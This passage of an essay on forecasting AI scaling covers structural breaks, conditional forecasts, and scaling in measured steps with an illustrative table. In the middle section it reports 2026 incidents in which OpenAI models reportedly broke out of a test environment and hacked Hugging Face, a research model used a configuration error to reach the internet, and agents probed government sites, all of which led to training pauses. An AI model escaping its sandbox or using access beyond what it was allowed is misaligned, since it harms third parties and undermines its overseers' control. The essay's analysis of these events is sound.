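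A single surprising result may be an extreme draw from the old distribution or the first sign of a shift to a new one. Hendry and Mizon note that independent draws from one distribution rarely produce two extreme values in a row, while results after a shift cluster around a new average. A second run at the same scale with a different seed can therefore separate the two explanations. Suppose the prior probability of a shift is 5 per cent, a shift would always cause a prediction error of the observed size, and a run without a shift has a 1 per cent chance of an error that large. The probability of a shift is then 84 per cent after one such error and 99.8 per cent after two. For the largest models, though, a second run would double the compute.

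Explaining a shift afterwards is much easier than forecasting it. Hendry and Mizon give the example of oil prices, which often help to explain past inflation but are at least as hard to forecast as inflation. Similarly, once a larger run has revealed a break, a researcher can add it to a scaling formula so that the formula fits all the runs, but this doesn't show where the next break is.

Forecasters can at least adapt quickly. By March 2009, Japanese exports had fallen 40 per cent in a year. According to the Oxford Martin School article, Hendry's audience at the Bank of Japan expected a recovery, but he forecast a further fall, and the annual decline eventually reached 70 per cent. His method predicts the next value from the latest value and its latest change. Hendry and Mizon found that its typical error over three years of monthly data was about a fifth smaller than a conventional model's.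 The method overshot at turning points and did slightly worse when nothing shifted.

Giving more weight to the latest models when fitting an AI trend involves the same trade-off. It corrects an outdated growth rate sooner, but forecasters may mistake one unusual release for a lasting change. They also still get no warning before a change happens.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A scaling forecast is usually conditional: if a developer trains this model with this much compute, its loss will be about 2.1. A forecast that some model will reach that loss by the end of the year is unconditional, and it also depends on someone doing the training. If a run has an 80 per cent chance of finishing in time, and a 90 per cent chance of reaching the predicted loss if it does, the chance of both is 72 per cent. If the developer cancels the run and nobody else reaches that loss in time, the unconditional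 forecast is wrong, but the conditional one has not been tested.

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show how such decisions can disrupt a timetable. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

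Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A curve fitted to compute and loss could not have predicted these dates, because they depended on security incidents, the company's response, and partly a judgment about capability. OpenAI said it slowed down partly because of preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach a critical level of cyber capability. A forecast that a model will be dangerous can therefore delay that model.

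The two pauses probably had little effect on calendar trends. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, stopping all progress for the pauses' combined 25 days would make the horizon at any later date about 15 per cent shorter. A one-year pause would make it about 90 per cent shorter.

Evidence about developers' intentions can narrow this uncertainty, but intentions change. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled back this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

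Decisions also affect which forecasts anyone can check. Suppose one planned run in five would produce a model with some dangerous behaviour, and small-scale tests detect half of these cases. If the developer cancels the detected runs, only 11 per cent of the remaining runs show the behaviour. Someone who counts finished runs will underestimate how often the planned runs would have produced it.

Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how capabilities would develop under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. They point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Conditional forecasts also make disagreements easier to locate, because two people may agree on what a run would achieve and disagree only on whether the run will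 happen.

### Scaling in steps

A developer who can't predict a break can increase scale in steps and measure the results of each before taking the next. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess model behaviour and test its safeguards before restarting its largest run.

Smaller steps limit how far a run can go past a break before anyone measures the effect. The table divides a thousandfold increase in compute into equal steps on a logarithmic scale. It assumes that a break just beyond the latest run changes the exponent by 0.2, and that the old curve was otherwise exact.

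| Steps | Increase per step | Excess loss differs from forecast by up to | Compute for intermediate runs, as share of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000-fold | a factor of 4.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 32-fold | a factor of 2.0 | 3% |
| 3 | 10-fold | a factor of 1.6 | 11% |
| 10 | 2-fold | a factor of 1.15 | 100% |

Three steps remove much of the exposure and use about a tenth more compute. Ten steps double the compute, and each step also takes time for training, testing and analysis.

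Dividing an increase in scale into steps doesn't change the chance of meeting a break somewhere along the way. A small step can still bring a large surprise, since even a twofold increase could cross two sharp breaks close together.

Very small steps also make gradual changes harder to notice. If the forecast loss is 0.25 above a floor of 2.0, a 15 per cent error in that excess is only about 0.04, less than 2 per cent of the total loss. Variation between seeds could hide a difference that small, so the developer might need several runs per step, which would add to the cost.

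Safety measures require extra money, time and compute. OpenAI reports that its stricter security requirements caused great expense and delays in frontier research. It also estimates that monitoring inference (running a model to produce outputs) adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute that the inference uses.

The measurements are useful only if they can change the next decision. Sarma and colleagues advise policymakers to set triggers for reassessment in advance, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. A developer could also decide before each step which results would lead it to cancel the next one. Loss alone would be a poor trigger because it can match the forecast even as a dangerous ability appears. No trigger works for an ability that nobody tests for.
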